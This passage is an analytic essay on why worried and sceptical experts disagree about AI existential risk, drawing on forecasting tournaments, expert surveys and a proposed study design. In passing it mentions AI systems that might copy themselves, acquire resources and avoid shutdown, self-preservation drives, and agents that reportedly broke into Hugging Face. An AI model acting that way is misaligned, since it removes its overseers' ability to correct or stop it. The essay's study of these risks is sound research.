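The worried and sceptical participants barely converged. The median worried participant began with a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended with 20%, while the median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The definition covered only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, but the gap remained under a looser one. The median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years was 32% among the worried participants and 1% among the sceptics.

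Yet both groups expected powerful AI. The median worried participant gave an 88% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median sceptic gave 90%. So the simplest version of the capability account fails, because people with similar expectations about AI's capabilities gave estimates of catastrophe that differed by a factor of more than 150.

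The two groups disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought that the last few per cent of tasks might need people for a long time, that robots would lag behind software, and that businesses would be slow to adopt new systems. They also doubted that AI would develop goals that gave it a reason to kill everyone, saying that this was possible but that nobody had shown it was likely.

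The groups were much closer over a longer period, so much of their disagreement was about timing. The worried group estimated a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life much worse within the next thousand years, and the sceptics estimated 30%.

This supports a more specific version of the capability account, in which worried people expect AI to overtake humans soon and to have dangerous goals. But that version comes close to restating the fear. A full explanation would also have to account for why one well-informed person expects AI to be in charge by 2045 and another expects it four centuries later.

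### Why new evidence might not bring them together

Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The best question for reducing disagreement was whether testers would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A worried participant with the alias Yael put the chance of catastrophe at about 23%, and would have raised it to 30.5% if the answer was yes and lowered it to 19.4% if it was no. Blake, a sceptic, would have stayed at about 0.2% either way.

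A "yes" would therefore have moved the two further apart. Both thought "no" was more likely, and their disagreement would shrink by only about one percentage point, or 5%, when averaged over the two answers. Blake was less responsive than most sceptics, whose median estimate would have risen from 0.1% to 1% after a "yes". This tenfold increase would still have left them far below the worried group.

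Participants were also poor at predicting their own reactions. Worried forecasters often said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates. But of the six who lowered their estimates during the project, three said they did so because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI risk.

### Two meanings of "worldview"

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups had fundamental worldview disagreements that went beyond AI, by which they meant different assumptions about how the world changes and what counts as good evidence. Sceptics assumed that large changes usually take a long time and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group thought more about cases in which a cleverer species had wiped out others, as humans did with large mammals on most continents.

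These assumptions have no obvious politics, unlike the preferences about social order that cultural theory calls worldviews. A socialist and a libertarian can both expect technology to spread slowly. But the assumptions can lead to enormously different estimates of risk. Many of the sceptics listed the things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five such steps and each has a 30% chance, to use invented numbers, the probability of extinction is 0.24%. Worried participants tended to list what would have to go right. If humanity needs five safeguards to hold and each has an 80% chance, the probability of extinction is 67%.

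The two kinds of worldview may still be connected. A sceptic who trusts society to adapt to AI sounds rather like the individualist who sees nature as a ball that always rolls back to the bottom of the bowl. Rosenberg and colleagues did not report participants' political values, so their study can't show whether individualists were more likely to reason this way. They suggest professional training, personality and social incentives as other possible causes.

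The sceptics said they would learn most from seeing superforecasters become worried. The median sceptic would have learned nothing from several well-known alignment researchers halving their estimates of the risk, though the worried group would have found this among the most informative events. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of new evidence, and were not just following their friends. That is plausible, but it does not explain why the two groups trusted different people. Kahan's experiments suggest that values may be one reason.

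### Do arguments about extinction turn on values?

Koçak and colleagues studied podcast guests and found few disagreements about what is desirable, which they treat as a challenge to cultural explanations. They sort the premises of each argument into definitions, present facts, forecasts, causes and values. Two language models analyse each argument separately, and a third combines their results. The models also fill in premises that speakers left unstated, which matters because speakers left more than 40% of their value judgements implicit.

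The researchers then compared what opponents disagreed about with what they talked about. In the debate on extinction, values made up about 17% of the premises but only 11% of the basic disagreements. Forecasts made up 11% of the premises and 26% of the disagreements. In the debate about AI companions, values accounted for a third of the disagreements, so the method seems able to detect conflicts over values where they exist.

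This is good evidence that optimists and pessimists don't want different outcomes, but it doesn't show that values play no part in what they expect. Koçak and colleagues also cite the 2023 collaboration as independent support for the view that moral conflict does not drive the dispute, but that project was not designed to measure moral values. Months of discussion left the dispute almost unchanged, which could happen whether or not moral conflict drives it.

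### Knowing the arguments

Another possibility is that sceptics haven't studied the case for concern. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. Respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, then said how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

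One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. It is central to many arguments for AI catastrophe, but 63% of the experts had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23). Similarly, 15% of the experts who knew about scalable oversight (methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

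Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement with them. But the correlation of −0.23 explains only about 5% of the variance, no more than worldviews usually explain. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have a reason to learn the vocabulary.

Much of the correlation may come from the safety researchers, who made up about 9% of the respondents and came mostly from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If the safety researchers were 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, and familiarity made no difference within either group, their presence would still produce a correlation of about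 −0.18.

Knowing a term is also different from knowing the argument behind it. Most experts in Field's survey did not know the phrase "instrumental convergence", yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. A better survey would describe the argument in plain words and ask whether respondents had encountered it.

Field also ran an experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts: a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy on several dangerous technologies, a dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that did not mention catastrophe. None of the texts had a clear effect on opinions. But only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. Five minutes of reading is also too little to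 learn a subject.

The 2023 collaboration is a stronger test of whether exposure to the arguments raises concern. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, questioned specialists and could summarise the worried group's case well, yet their estimates hardly rose. Selection affects this result too, because Rosenberg and colleagues recruited sceptics who had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in an earlier tournament, after months of discussing such risks. Anyone the arguments had persuaded in 2022 would not have qualified for the sceptical group. The result therefore shows that some careful people remain unconvinced, but we can infer little from it about the researchers in Field's survey who had never encountered the arguments.

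### Have sceptics moved as AI improved?

If beliefs about capabilities produce the fear, sceptics should become more worried as AI exceeds their expectations. It has exceeded many of them. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given the AI advances that later happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

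The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and the worried group were about equally accurate overall across 38 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and other subjects. The worried group was more accurate about the speed of AI progress, but that does not mean it is right about extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both raised their forecasts of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026. This supports only the first half of the prediction, because a person can expect a greater impact without expecting a catastrophe.

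The AI Impacts surveys asked about catastrophe, and the mean estimate of its probability rose by about two percentage points between 2023 and December 2024. Later evidence mostly concerns policy or comes from prominent individuals. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems, but respondents could favour that because of lost jobs or cyberattacks rather than fear of catastrophe.

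Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that some observers who used to doubt arguments about AI takeover have partly changed their minds. Among people who were already worried, the most extreme fears are now about the next few years rather than perhaps a decade away. The most influential new evidence was a November report by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. It concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic withheld the most important data, and one sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much". Alarm and scepticism are both reasonable responses to incomplete evidence, but which one a person has may depend on their earlier beliefs.

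Other sceptics have not changed their views. Financial Express' *Apocalypse vs acceleration*, written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, quotes Jensen Huang saying there is "zero chance" of AI ending the world by 2030. It also describes an August 2026 manifesto in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that concern about AI is overstated and that concentrated control is the greater danger. Both men's companies would lose money in a slowdown, so they are poor examples of how disinterested sceptics respond.

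The psychologist Steven Pinker has less at stake. Alexander, an opponent of Pinker's in this debate, accuses him in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* of having thought, with each new generation of OpenAI's models since 2019, that AI was unlikely to become more intelligent. Pinker's objection is partly conceptual. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and has to learn about the world through observation and experiment. Someone who doubts the danger for that reason need not change their mind whenever a model passes a harder test.

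Expectations about capabilities have therefore followed events, at least among the forecasters on the panel, but fear of catastrophe seems to have followed them less closely. The most useful evidence would be new estimates from the 22 people in the 2023 study, because they wrote down in advance what would change their minds.

### Choosing to work on AI

People who fear AI may also take jobs in the field because of that fear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people have the skills to work on AI and 5% of them fear a catastrophe. If one in a hundred of the unworried and one in twenty of the worried go into AI, the field gains 9,500 unworried people and 2,500 worried ones. About 21% of those who join are worried, about four times the share among everyone with the skills, although nobody changed their mind after joining.

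The field could contain many researchers who like technology and fear AI catastrophe even if worldviews had no influence on fear. If fear affects who enters the field and politics does not, the worried researchers will be about as individualist as other people with the same skills. They will also like technology, because people who dislike it seldom learn to program.

Selection almost certainly explains part of the concern among safety researchers, whose job is to prevent the danger. It explains less about the rest of the field, because most academics thought the subject was fringe until about 2023, and few of the machine-learning researchers who answer large surveys can have chosen their careers because of it. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed after decades of work. Fear also leads some people to leave, as when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and presumably keeps others from applying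 to AI companies. Selection could therefore raise or lower the overall level of concern, and its effect would differ between a safety institute and a company's product team.

People also select themselves into surveys and studies, which is probably much of why the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave a mean estimate about three times as high as AI researchers had.

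Selection is also only a partial explanation, because it doesn't account for why some people were afraid before they chose a career. They may have read the arguments as students, or had values that made the arguments convincing.

### Measuring what worldviews add

A single survey could compare these explanations if it measured all of them in the same people. It would work roughly as follows.

1. Invite a random sample of authors from the main AI conferences, along with staff of AI companies. Ask everyone who declines one short question about AI risk, to check whether the worried are more likely to take part.
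2. Start with Kahan's twelve worldview items, before any mention of AI. Check that people from different countries answer them consistently, and use versions developed for other countries where they don't.
3. Ask when AI will outperform people at nearly all work and how suddenly that will happen, without mentioning danger. Then test whether respondents recognise the main arguments for and against concern, instead of asking how well they know them.
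4. Record each person's employer, role, shares in AI companies, year of entry and reasons for entering the field.
5. Define AI catastrophe precisely and ask for its probability by 2100. Analyse the answers on a scale where going from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as going from 1% to 10%. Otherwise a few very high estimates will dominate the result.

The researchers would then fit two statistical models. The first would predict the estimates of catastrophe from expected capabilities, familiarity, employer and the other background answers. The second would add the two worldview scores and their combination, to distinguish egalitarian individualists from other respondents. The difference in variance explained would show how much worldviews add to the prediction.

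Suppose the first model explains 30% of the variance and the second 31%, while worldviews alone explain 5%. Worldviews then add only one percentage point, but the other four may still matter. Individualism might make people expect AI to develop gradually, which makes them calm. Controlling for expected capabilities would hide that influence, because it compares only people with similar expectations. Controlling for employer raises a similar problem, since worried people may choose safer employers. The researchers should therefore report all three figures and test whether worldviews predict expected capabilities.

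The explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Worldviews by themselves | Worldviews after controls | The same people over several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural theory and cultural cognition | Individualists are less worried, egalitarians more | A difference remains, or worldviews predict expected capabilities | People with different values react differently to the same news |
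| Expected capabilities | Little or no difference | No difference | Worry rises and falls with expected capabilities, whatever people's values |
| Familiarity | Little or no difference | No difference | People become more worried after learning the arguments |
| Selection | Little or no difference | No difference | Worry comes before the choice of job and changes little afterwards |

Several of the explanations could be partly right, and a single survey would not separate them well. If it found that worried people know more about the arguments, either the worry or the knowledge could have come first. To find out which, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly, including students who have not yet chosen a job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about forecasting surveys, where a consistent panel may help to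 separate real changes of mind from noise.

If the other factors explain 30% of the variance, about 330 complete answers would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the two worldview scores explain another two percentage points, and about 665 would be needed if they explain only one. The combined score would need somewhat more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public that may be suitable. The survey already collects repeated forecasts about AI's progress and could add the worldview items to one of its monthly rounds.
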